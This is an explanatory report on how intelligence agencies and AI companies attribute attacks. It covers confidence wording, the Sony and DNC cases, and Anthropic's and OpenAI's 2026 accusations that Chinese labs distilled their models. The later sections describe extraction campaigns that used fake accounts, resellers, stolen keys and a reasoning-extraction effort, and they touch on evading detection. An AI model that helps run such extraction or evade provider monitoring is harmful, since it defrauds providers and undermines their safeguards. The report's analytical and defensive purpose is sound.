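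The NSA thought the support for the conclusion was weaker, but it did not dispute the conclusion itself. According to the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), the first draft had combined the "aspired" judgement with two others, that Russia wanted to undermine faith in American democracy and that it wanted to denigrate Clinton. Several good sources supported those two, and everyone at the drafting meeting was comfortable with high confidence in them. The NSA and a few other participants objected to giving the "aspired" judgement the same level, citing the small number of sources, the lack of corroboration and the possibility of a different conclusion. The drafters then made it a separate judgement.

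An annex to the classified version of the assessment defined the levels. High confidence generally meant "high-quality information from multiple sources", while moderate confidence meant information that was credible and plausible but not sufficiently corroborated. The "aspired" judgement depended heavily on one secret CIA report, so the CIA's reviewers concluded in 2025 that it had not merited high confidence and that the NSA's moderate confidence was closer to the standards.

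Trump's CIA director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered that review, and the president had an obvious interest in its result. The fourth volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's earlier report, *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, was milder and found the differing confidence levels "justified and properly represented". But on the annex's own wording, the NSA had the better argument, since one central report is not "multiple sources". The CIA's reviewers considered the assessment as a whole defensible and did not dispute the secret report's credibility.

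None of the three agencies attached a probability word to the "aspired" judgement. Readers of the public version know that the NSA considered the support weaker, but they cannot tell whether it thought the judgement was 95% or 75% likely to be true, or whether the CIA would have given a different figure. Readers of any accusation that gives a confidence level but no probability likewise cannot tell how likely the accuser thinks it is to be true.

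The first draft also shows the danger of applying one confidence level to several claims. If the three judgements had been left together, readers could have taken "high confidence" to apply to the weaker one as well as the well-supported ones. ODNI says a cyber attribution is usually a series of judgements, on matters such as the likely perpetrator, the possible motives and any role that a foreign government played. A distillation accusation has at least as many parts. For example, when Anthropic attributes campaigns to three labs "with high confidence", the phrase covers who was responsible for the campaigns, but not how much the labs' models gained.

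### How readers interpret the words

Fixed vocabularies exist because analysts found that readers misunderstood their wording. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". The CIA's Sherman Kent, who recalled the episode in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), had personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what the phrase meant, Kent learned that the chairman and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

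Publishing a scale doesn't solve the problem if readers never consult it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the terms in Directive 203 on 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. Each participant read eight sentences from US intelligence reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the authors meant.

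The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. Someone who took "very unlikely", which the directive defines as 5 to 20%, to mean 1 to 15% would score 53%, because the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together. The average overlap was 32% for participants who saw only the words, and 66% when the official range appeared in brackets after the word. Putting the range behind a link, or in a box that appeared when the reader hovered over the word, did not help substantially.

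Agreement about doubled when the numbers were printed beside the words, but 66% is still low for people who had the official range in front of them. Wintle and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by David Budescu and colleagues, which used statements about climate change and found even lower agreement. Participants' interpretations matched the official meaning 40% of the time with the numbers in brackets, and 27% of the time with a link to a table, which they opened only about one time in eight. Budescu's team suggested that people's existing beliefs, including their politics, influenced how they read the words. The same could easily happen with an accusation against a Chinese company.

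*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2023) reports that a later study, with samples from 24 countries and in 17 languages, also found an advantage in printing both the word and its number. These experiments concerned probability words, so they don't establish how readers interpret "high confidence", which has no official number.

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports two experiments. In the second, probability words communicated an implied recommendation more clearly than they communicated a probability, and numbers did the reverse. An official who reads that a lab "likely" distilled a model may therefore take it as a suggestion to act, even if the analyst meant only that the chance was about 60%.

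The analyst may also not have had the official range in mind. A former US analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the directive's framework. This is one person's recollection, in an opinion piece that argues for replacing the seven bands with four, but it is a reason not to assume that every official "likely" means 55 to 80%. Many public accusations use neither scale. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that the governments it studied had stated a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few instances.

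### What "high confidence" means when a company uses it

Directive 203 applies to US intelligence agencies, and companies may use its vocabulary however they like. Some publish definitions, including the security company Sophos, which adapted its own from ODNI's. Its *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* reserves high confidence for judgements with consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources, few gaps and assumptions, and little potential for deception. Sophos' researchers must also have considered alternatives. Moderate confidence means the information is credible but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence, and low confidence covers fragmentary information and questionable sources. Sophos attaches no percentages to the levels and warns that even a high-confidence judgement may be wrong.

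*From Chatter to Chain of Custody*, by the intelligence firm Qintel, gives a rougher rule, in which confidence rises when independent kinds of evidence, such as servers, malware and the online history of the people involved, point to the same explanation. Under this rule, two kinds that agree are enough for a client to act on, provided that the alternatives have become weaker. That condition is important because, in the invented case above, two independent indicators produced a 92% probability from one starting point and 50% from another.

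When a company uses "high confidence" without defining it, readers can infer that the company believes the accusation and is willing to be publicly associated with it, but not how probable the accusation is, how many sources support it or whether anyone tested another explanation. They also can't assume that two companies mean the same thing, since even US agencies under the same directive have used different criteria.

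A company's past attributions may help readers interpret what it means by "high confidence". If it has also published judgements with moderate or low confidence, readers can compare the evidence it required for each level. If it has only announced high confidence, readers can't use the phrase to tell its strong cases from its weak ones, and have to judge the accusation on the evidence it has published.

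## How do governments make a public case from secret evidence?

A government that blames another state for an intrusion often withholds the evidence that convinced it. More may come out over the following months or years, through speeches, leaks and criminal charges. In the two best-documented American cases, outsiders waited nearly two years or longer for a detailed account.

### What secret sources add, and how publication destroys them

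The traces on a victim's computers rarely reveal who ordered the attack, but intelligence agencies can look for that on the attacker's side. An agency may watch the attackers work by planting malware in their network, intercept a call in which an official approves the plan, or learn from a human agent why the official approved it. In January 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant and the television programme Nieuwsuur reported that Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of APT29, the Russian group, in 2014. The Dutch also took over a security camera and could see who entered the hackers' room.

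Intelligence agencies can easily lose a source by publishing what they learned from it. If an agency publishes one sentence from an intercepted message, the people who wrote and received it learn which channel is unsafe. They can change phones, clean their computers or look for the colleague who talked. The agency can then no longer use that source to investigate the last attack or get warning of the next one. American news organisations reported in 2019 that the CIA had extracted an informant from Russia in 2017, partly because officials feared that coverage of Russian election interference would expose the informant.

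Secrecy can also hide a weak case. In *Attack Attribution in Cyberspace* (2015), the security specialist Bruce Schneier imagined that the NSA might have evidence such as phone calls about the hack of Sony Pictures, or even Kim Jong Un's approval of the plan. But he pointed out that he could have written the same about Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 invasion. An outsider who hears only that the evidence is secret cannot tell whether it is strong or weak.

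### Why governments accuse, and why they wait

Intelligence agencies judge who was responsible for a cyber operation, but political leaders usually decide whether to announce the finding. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment explains the US government's reasons for announcing such findings in a chapter of *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022).

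Governments accuse hackers publicly in part to deter attacks. Leaders who expect exposure and punishment may order fewer attacks, and hackers who fear sanctions or arrest abroad may refuse the work. In 2015, after American accusations, indictments and threats of sanctions, China agreed not to hack for trade secrets to gain a commercial advantage. US officials and security firms saw less Chinese espionage for a while, but it later returned to its earlier level. Bateman considers it an open question how much accusations deter, because outsiders see only a fraction of intrusions and cannot separate the effect of an accusation from other causes.

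Deterrence also gives a government a reason to sound surer than it is. As Schneier argued, the United States benefits if its adversaries believe it can always identify an attacker.

Other aims call for different kinds of disclosure. To warn potential victims, a government needs to release malware samples and server addresses. It does not need to name a state, although the name may help defenders guess what the intruder wants. US law requires a public accusation for sanctions and indictments, but not for a retaliatory cyber operation. To build a coalition, officials can show allies the evidence in private. In 2021 the European Union, NATO and several other governments joined the United States in criticising hacking that Washington attributed to China's Ministry of State Security. Such support shows that the allies found the case persuasive enough to endorse, but it adds little independent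 evidence if they all relied on American intelligence.

A government can accuse another state without alleging that it broke international rules. In 2015, James Clapper, then US director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect in the theft of US government personnel records and added that the United States would have done the same if it had the chance.

Governments may stay silent because they lack confidence in the finding, fear retaliation or want to finish a negotiation with the suspect. An announcement can also create public pressure for a harsher response than leaders want, and it sets a precedent for other countries to name American hackers. But leaders do not fully control when an accusation becomes public. Mandiant published its findings on APT1 more than a year before US prosecutors charged any of the unit's officers, and a US senator blamed Iran for attacks on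 American banks before the administration did.

### Sony Pictures: from three bullet points to 170 pages

In November 2014, a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace wrecked thousands of computers at Sony Pictures and published the company's private files. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate Kim Jong Un.

The first accusations against North Korea came from unnamed officials. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Did the DPRK Hack Sony?* (2014) that the supposed leaks must have been an official statement without a name attached, because so many major news organisations had run the story at about the same time. Readers had no evidence to examine and nobody to hold responsible if the story was wrong.

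On 19 December, the FBI publicly accused North Korea of the Sony attack in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*. It gave three technical grounds and withheld its other evidence to protect its sources. The malware resembled earlier North Korean malware, the infrastructure overlapped with that of earlier North Korean activity, and the tools resembled those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. Researchers with copies of the malware could test some of the resemblances themselves. But all three grounds relied on comparisons with activity that the FBI already blamed on North Korea, so a reader had to accept those earlier attributions too.

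Many specialists were unconvinced. Schneier called the evidence circumstantial and noted that the attackers had not mentioned the film until the press did. He thought hackers with an old grudge against Sony, or possibly an insider, were more likely culprits. Marc Rogers, another security specialist, favoured the insider theory and argued that the addresses written into the malware belonged to public proxies, relays that hackers of any nationality could use. Slate's *Sony Hacks and North Korea* (2015) pointed out that the proxies' public history could not disprove the FBI's claim that North Korean addresses had communicated with them. Outsiders could not confirm the claim either without records of the traffic.

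The FBI's director, James Comey, responded in a speech on 7 January, *Addressing the Cyber Security Threat* (2015). He wanted to show the public as much as possible about "the why" while showing the attackers as little as possible about "the how". He had persuaded the intelligence agencies to declassify one new fact, which was that the attackers usually sent threats through proxies but had several times connected directly from addresses that only North Koreans used. He also said a team from across the intelligence agencies had looked for other explanations and ended up agreeing with the FBI.

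The direct connections were potentially much stronger evidence than a resemblance in code. But Comey published no addresses, times or logs, so the public had only his description, and sceptics replied that a hacker could have faked the location. Just Security observed that even this limited disclosure had a drawback, since the attackers, having heard the speech, were less likely to make the mistake of connecting directly again.

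Eleven days later, The New York Times published *N.S.A. Breached North Korean Networks Before Sony Attack, Officials Say* (2015). Unnamed officials and experts told the newspaper that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, with help from South Korea, and had planted malware to track the country's hackers. They said the evidence it collected was critical in persuading President Obama to accuse North Korea. Readers could confirm part of the background from an NSA document that Der Spiegel had just published, which gave some details of the South Korean help, but they still could not see what the NSA had recorded about Sony. The report also raised the question of why the United States had not warned the company. Officials said the first malicious emails had not looked unusual.

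Schneier changed his mind later that year, and in *Good Article on the Sony Attack* (2015) he credited an article about the government's reaction, apparently the one in the Times. This was reasonable, because a government that had spent four years inside North Korea's networks was in a good position to know who attacked Sony. But the article explained how the United States could have known, and included little of what the government had found.

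The fullest account came in September 2018, when prosecutors unsealed charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. The document was a criminal complaint, in which an investigator swears to the facts before a judge, though people often call it an indictment. The affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) is more than 170 pages long. Its sources included about 100 search warrants for roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and about 85 formal requests to foreign countries.

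According to the affidavit, the hackers used the same accounts, devices and malware features against Sony, Bangladesh's central bank and other victims. Park had accounts in his own name for his work at Chosun Expo, a front company for the North Korean government. Several links connected those accounts to others under the alias "Kim Hyon Woo", which the hackers used to prepare their attacks.

The affidavit also strengthened Comey's point about addresses. Through 2014 and 2015, malicious activity came from four North Korean IP addresses. In March 2016 it moved to four new ones, each higher than the one it replaced by the same number, as if someone had renumbered the network. The users also opened personal accounts from one of these addresses. Framing North Korea would have been possible, but much harder than faking one connection, because an outsider would have had to control the same few machines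 for years, through the change of addresses, while their regular users kept using them.

Readers could compare the malware with samples that security firms had already studied, but they could not check the account records, and the affidavit refers to the addresses as "#1" to "#8" without printing them. The link to Park himself is also weaker than the link to North Korea because, as the FBI acknowledged, he might have shared his accounts. Still, prosecutors built a detailed case without publishing what the NSA had seen, although they may have used secret intelligence to decide where to look.

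The Treasury imposed sanctions on Park and Chosun Expo the same day. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, ended with a reminder that the charges were "merely accusations". A grand jury later indicted Park and two other men, in December 2020 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Indictment*, 2020).

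### The Democratic National Committee

In June 2016, the security firm CrowdStrike announced that two Russian groups had broken into the network of the Democratic National Committee (DNC). The US government made its own case in four stages.

| Date | What the government published | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2016 | A short statement blaming Russia | No technical evidence in the statement, only what CrowdStrike had already released |
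| 29 December 2016 | A malware signature, 876 IP addresses and a list of group names | What the addresses and malware were, but not how they related to the DNC |
| 6 January 2017 | An assessment of Russia's aims | Russia's open propaganda, but not the evidence about the hacking |
| 13 July 2018 | An indictment of 12 Russian officers | Public posts, website registrations and some bitcoin payments, but not the records linking them to the officers |

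In the October statement, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and ODNI (2016) said the intelligence agencies were "confident" that the Russian government had directed the thefts. They inferred from the scope and sensitivity of the operation that only Russia's most senior officials could have authorised it. Someone had also probed state election systems, mostly from servers operated by a Russian company, but the agencies said they could not yet attribute that activity to the Russian government. Because they had treated a server's location as insufficient evidence, readers had some reason to think they held better evidence about the DNC.

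The December report, known as Grizzly Steppe, was supposed to supply technical detail. It was the first in its series to attribute activity to a country, according to a summary reposted by the blogger Dissent in *GRIZZLY STEPPE* (2016). Fortune (2016) reported that many security specialists were disappointed with the report. One of them, Robert M. Lee, a former Air Force cyberwarfare officer, complained that its technical indicators had nothing to do with the attribution.

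In The Intercept's *The U.S. Government Thinks Thousands of Russian Hackers Are Reading My Blog* (2017), the journalist Micah Lee found that nearly half of the listed addresses were exit points of Tor, a free network that hides where its users are. Traffic from such an address could come from anyone in the world. According to SecurityWeek, the security firm Wordfence counted only 134 Tor exit points among the 876 addresses, or about 15%. The counts may differ because computers join and leave Tor, so the result depends on the period checked. Wordfence also found that the malware was an old version of a commonly available tool.

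These findings showed that the published indicators were poor evidence against Russia, though they did not clear it, since its hackers could also have used Tor and a free tool. Just Security's *The DHS/FBI Report on Russian Hacking was a Predictable Failure* criticized the agencies for not stating how confident they were in each indicator. A network defender might want a long list that includes doubtful addresses, because a false alarm does little harm, but someone assessing an accusation needs a short list that explains how each entry is linked to the accused. The agencies tried to serve both readers with one document, and Donald Trump's supporters could use its flaws to dismiss the whole case.

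ODNI had promised to publish as much of a wider review's findings as it could without exposing sources. In January 2017 it released the assessment in which the NSA expressed moderate confidence in one judgement. Delbert Tran notes in *The Law of Attribution* that the 25-page document contained little of the evidence for Russia's involvement in the hacking. A spokesman for Vladimir Putin had already told the Americans to produce proof or stop talking about it. Tran thinks the agencies may have had good reasons to withhold evidence, but that doing so left room for people across the political spectrum to doubt them.

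The July 2018 indictment was far more specific. Special Counsel Robert Mueller charged 12 officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, and gave each officer's unit and role. According to the indictment, officers used a Moscow server on 15 June 2016 to search for several English phrases, including "some hundred sheets" and "worldwide known". A few hours later, the online persona Guccifer 2.0, who claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker, published a blog post containing those phrases. The prosecutors also accused the GRU of hacking a state election board, going further than the agencies had in October 2016.

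Anyone could read the post and find the phrases. The searches were the more important half of the evidence, but the public had only the prosecutors' word for them. Like Comey, the prosecutors disclosed what they had learned and kept the method secret. The indictment did not explain how investigators had obtained records from a server in Moscow.

An indictment is better evidence than an anonymous briefing, because named prosecutors make specific claims that they must be ready to prove beyond reasonable doubt if a defendant appears. But a grand jury normally hears only the prosecution's side, and prosecutors who charge Russian officers in Moscow can expect never to face a defence lawyer. Mueller also charged a Russian company, Concord Management, over propaganda on social media, and it did send American lawyers to contest the case and demand the evidence. In 2020, the Justice Department dropped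 the charges against the company shortly before trial, partly because it feared that a trial would expose investigative methods.

### Four Russians in The Hague

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russians who had parked a rented car beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The boot contained equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks, with its antenna pointed at the building. The OPCW was then examining the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in England. The men had diplomatic passports, and the Netherlands expelled them the same day.

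On 4 October, the Dutch government publicly named the four men as GRU officers and displayed their passports, photographs of the equipment and a taxi receipt for a journey from a street beside a GRU base to a Moscow airport. A laptop contained traces of earlier trips, including one to a Swiss hotel during an anti-doping conference. The United States charged the four men and three other GRU officers on the same day.

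Outsiders could check much of this without Dutch help. The investigative group Bellingcat searched Russian vehicle records and found that one of the men had registered a car at the address of GRU Unit 26165, one of the two units in the DNC indictment. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the visit routine, which confirmed that the men had been there but didn't explain the antenna.

The Dutch had caught the operators in person, so they could connect the machine, the people and the state, which investigators working from remote traces can rarely do. Publishing the evidence also gave away unusually little, because the Russians already knew what the Dutch had seized and officials could show it without explaining in detail how they had come to watch the team. Few accusers will have these advantages. For example, an AI provider that describes how it recognised suspicious accounts may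 teach their operators to avoid detection.

### China's objections, and its own accusations

In July 2021, the United States and its allies blamed China for hacking Microsoft's Exchange email software. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that the technical details Washington had released did not form a complete chain of evidence. China has held since 2015 that states must substantiate such accusations. The United States and Britain maintain that international law does not require them to publish evidence.

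A legal chapter from the Chinese side of the project by Levite and colleagues objects to governments accusing rivals without showing their evidence. It argues that such accusations are easy to make, so they are a weak deterrent, and that the accused may dismiss them as slander. Countries with strong intelligence services can also keep accusing the same few rivals, who become more resentful each time. The chapter proposes that an accuser should first have to consult the accused state confidentially, within a time limit, and should publish enough evidence for others to cross-check.

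The best American answer is the government's record on attribution, which Bateman's chapter describes. He found no US government attribution of a cyber operation that later proved wrong, and argued that leaks, whistleblowers and rival findings from private firms discourage officials from misrepresenting what their analysts believe. The Sony and DNC cases fit that account, since later disclosures supported the first accusations. But if the evidence stays secret and the accused never appears in court, an error may never come to light. A good record is a reason to take the next accusation seriously, but it can't replace evidence about the case itself.

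China has also become an accuser. In 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published three reports arguing that US agencies had invented the story of Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that the US attributes to China. One report cited Marble, a CIA tool that WikiLeaks published in 2017 and that could disguise the origin of malware, such as by adding Chinese text. Outsiders can examine Marble, and it shows that the CIA had the means to plant a false flag, but it isn't evidence that anyone planted one in this case.

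In April 2025 police in Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted in February. The police named individuals, as American indictments do, but did not publish records that would let an outsider connect them to the attacks. The virus centre had earlier counted more than 270,000 attacks on the Games' systems and attributed most to addresses in the United States, but the location of an address does not identify its user, as with the Tor addresses in Grizzly Steppe.

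That October, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time, starting with its staff's mobile phones. China's national computer emergency team released a technical report the same day, with a timeline and a description of the tools. The team compared one of them to DanderSpritz, an NSA program. This case was more substantial than the one from Harbin because specialists could assess the comparison. But a group called the Shadow Brokers had put DanderSpritz on the internet in 2017, so other hackers could have copied it. The ministry said it had irrefutable evidence, but outsiders could not verify that, just as they could not verify the FBI's claims about Sony in December 2014.

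## How have AI companies identified the labs they accuse?

After an intrusion, investigators work from whatever traces the intruder left on the victim's machines. An AI provider that suspects distillation has better records, because every suspicious request reached its own service. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used their records to accuse Chinese labs by name. They published totals and conclusions but almost none of the records.

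### Three labs in February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had identified the labs from IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (information that accompanies a prompt, such as details of the account or software that sent it). It also said that industry partners had seen the same activity on their own platforms "in some cases". Anthropic did not say which, so readers cannot tell whether anyone else's records support the accusation against a particular lab.

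| Lab | Exchanges | Anthropic's stated grounds for naming the lab |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Metadata that led to specific researchers at the lab |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product roadmap |

The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. This suggests that one operator ran them, but only the metadata connects that operator to DeepSeek. A researcher at a lab might query Claude for a private project, but few such projects would need a network of synchronised accounts.

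Some of the DeepSeek prompts also looked like the work of a model developer. They asked Claude to grade answers against a scoring guide, which is useful for reinforcement learning, or to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. These prompts are good evidence of what the operator wanted but weaker evidence that the operator was DeepSeek, since any Chinese company with a chatbot has to handle such questions.

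How much the Moonshot match proves depends on which details matched, and Anthropic did not describe them. Anyone can copy a name and job title from a public profile, including a reseller who needs plausible identities for fake accounts. But a reseller would have no obvious reason to pick senior staff at Moonshot, and people trying to hide do make careless mistakes. The hackers of Sony Pictures, for example, made one when they connected directly from North Korea.

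Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model that Anthropic believed the company was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Legitimate developers also switch quickly to new models, so this does little to distinguish extraction from ordinary use. The match between the campaign's timing and MiniMax's roadmap is more useful because it concerns one company's plans, although Anthropic did not publish the dates it compared.

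The February disclosure therefore gives some support to the extraction claim and lists the kinds of evidence behind the operator claim. To argue that the labs used the outputs in training, Anthropic relied largely on what the prompts seemed designed to produce. To argue that this was wrong, it cited its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported this as an allegation that the labs had "violated corporate law", a broader charge than the one in the statement it quoted.

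OpenAI sent a disclosure to the House Select Committee on China the same month. According to Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had developed code to access American models. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI also described attempts by Chinese actors to recreate the whole process of training a model. These allegations concern the extraction of outputs and who carried it out, but they do not establish which finished model, if any, was trained on those outputs.

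Just Security regards OpenAI's disclosure as corroboration of Anthropic's. Two providers with separate logs provide stronger evidence than one. But Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI labs, so the two companies may have relied on some of the same clues in deciding whom to accuse. Readers would need to know what OpenAI had found before it received anything from Anthropic.

### Alibaba and the problem of volume

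Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported in June that Anthropic had taken a new accusation to US senators. It alleged that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (28.8 million, according to CyberScoop). Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, wrote that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June.

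The head of a security company told CyberScoop that at this volume, 28.8 million exchanges, "the goal was clearly replication". Although the total is large, it comes to about 26 exchanges per account per day over 25,000 accounts and 45 days. A single coding assistant can send that many requests in an hour. If Anthropic had looked at the accounts one at a time, most of them might have seemed like ordinary customers.

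The volume of 28.8 million exchanges becomes suspicious only after an investigator has shown that the accounts are linked. If they are not, the figure is the combined traffic of many unrelated customers. The total therefore cannot be evidence that the accounts are linked.

### Seven labs in September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs with high confidence. It repeated the accusations against Alibaba and the three labs accused in February, and added Zhipu (which uses the name Z.ai abroad), Xiaomi and SenseTime.

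| Lab | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | No total | No dates |
| MiniMax | No total | No dates |

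The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek's daily rate during its two weeks was more than three times Moonshot's average. Alibaba's 151 million and the 28.8 million from June can't be added together because their periods overlap.

An exchange also doesn't necessarily become a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers. Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges for training. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, but most of them served to clean up material Zhipu had already collected. Multiplying the totals by a typical number of tokens per exchange would therefore probably overestimate the amount of training data.

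Nathan Lambert thought the 150,000 exchanges alleged in February would have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's models. The July total is about 80 times larger, so his judgement no longer covers the whole accusation. Nobody outside DeepSeek and Anthropic can say how many of the new exchanges were useful for training.

Anthropic went much further in its claims about training than it had in February. It alleged that Alibaba had used Claude's outputs to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Ordinary traffic records would not show that the outputs had been used this way.

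According to the report, some of the accused labs also used Claude as an assistant in their own AI research, which may explain how Anthropic identified them. Alibaba used it to help develop internal infrastructure, and SenseTime used it to write a distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. An engineer who asks Claude to repair a training script may send Anthropic the script, the data file names and the run's error messages, which could be stronger evidence than anything in a traffic log.

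Anthropic published no scripts or file names, so outsiders cannot tell whether it saw "Qwen 3.7" in a lab's own code or inferred the version from release dates. Even a genuine script might have come from an experiment that the lab abandoned before it built the released model.

According to Anthropic, SenseTime's pipeline included transcripts that data vendors had collected from users of other applications and sold. If so, a search of SenseTime's training data would find the transcripts even if a search for its accounts found nothing.

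Anthropic accused MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company that offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models. It took the absence of Chinese models, including MiniMax's own, as a sign that MiniMax had set up the service to harvest conversations. A simpler commercial explanation is that people in China can buy Chinese models directly and have less need of a grey-market reseller for them. Proof that the transcripts reached MiniMax's training teams would settle the matter better than the reseller's product list. Anthropic also said the shell company had no obvious links to MiniMax, but did not explain how it had found a link.

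Anthropic said its own experiments had produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the labs it accused had collected. It did not report scores or sample sizes, or name the models it tested. The experiments suggest that distillation on this scale could improve a model, but a lab that already had good training data might gain much less than Anthropic's test models did.

None of the seven entries includes evidence that Beijing directed the distillation. Some of the customers whose requests ended up at Claude appeared to have government connections. Anthropic judged that a Moonshot customer analysing surveillance data about a single person was likely affiliated with the PLA. Engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau used DeepSeek. These customers apparently did not know that an American company would receive their data, and a government that had planned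 the scheme would have had good reason to keep the data from reaching one. The examples therefore suggest carelessness by the labs more than state control.

The report's allegation that Moonshot passed customers' requests on to Claude would be among the easiest to test. A customer could send Kimi, Moonshot's model, a request containing a random phrase and ask Anthropic whether the phrase had reached Claude. A match would be strong evidence for the allegation, but the lack of one would prove little, because Moonshot might have stopped or might pass on only some requests.

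Anthropic's September allegations are also more serious. The company says resellers opened accounts with stolen credit cards and used API keys stolen from legitimate companies. Anthropic mostly blames the resellers for this fraud, but a court might treat a lab's conduct as more than a breach of contract if the lab knew its supplier was doing this.

### OpenAI and the "core cluster"

On 30 September, OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It first noticed the activity on 1 July, and on 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 attempted requests from more than 4,000 users (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Disrupts Reasoning Extraction Campaign Linked to Moonshot AI Associates*, 2026). It later found related patterns in the prompts of more than 15,000 users, and said it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July.

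OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the activity "consistent with" adversarial distillation, which is cautious wording because evidence can be consistent with several explanations. The count also includes attempts, some of which may have failed.

OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot and was unsure whether all the activity was related, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). The company cited no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

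Neither news account gives the size of the core cluster. It might contain 50 users or 10,000, so a reader cannot attribute all 16,000 requests to people connected with Moonshot. Similar prompts do not prove a connection, because unrelated people can learn the same method from one another. "Associated with" could also describe an employee acting on instructions, a contractor, or someone who sold data to the company.

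Some of the coverage left out these limits. In *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, Ruberry (2026) wrote that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation to improve its own models. Ruberry treats the core cluster as the whole campaign and its operators as the company, and assumes that the purpose was to train Moonshot's models.

OpenAI separated the core cluster from the remaining activity, which is good practice because it lets the company be more confident about one part of the campaign than another. But it published even less support for its attribution than Anthropic, which at least listed the kinds of evidence it had used.

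The three public accusations support the six claims to different degrees.

| Claim | Anthropic, February | Anthropic, September | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Prompt patterns and one approximate example | Accounts of how most of the labs collected data | A pattern "consistent with" distillation |
| Operator | The kinds of evidence for each lab | Details of accounts and resellers, with little on how Anthropic linked them to the labs | An assertion about a "core cluster", without technical evidence |
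| Use in training | Mainly an inference from the prompts | Direct allegations, including three named Qwen versions | A possible use of the outputs |
| Effect on capability | A general assertion | Experiments, without results | No published estimate |
| State role | No evidence of direction | No evidence of direction | No reported allegation |
| Wrongfulness | Breach of terms and regional limits | Fraud by resellers and misuse of customer data as well | Breach of terms |

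### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

A provider with millions of customers cannot investigate each by hand, so it uses software to flag suspicious accounts. Even very accurate software can flag more innocent accounts than guilty ones if distillation is rare.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 distil its model. Its detector catches 99% of the distilling accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It would flag 990 distilling accounts and 4,995 others, so about 17% of the 5,985 flagged accounts would be distilling.

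The detector is still useful, since it narrows a million accounts to about 6,000 and misses only ten of the distilling accounts. But a flag is not proof, because about five out of six flagged accounts are innocent. That share depends on how common distillation is. If only 100 accounts were distilling, about 98% of flagged accounts would be innocent.

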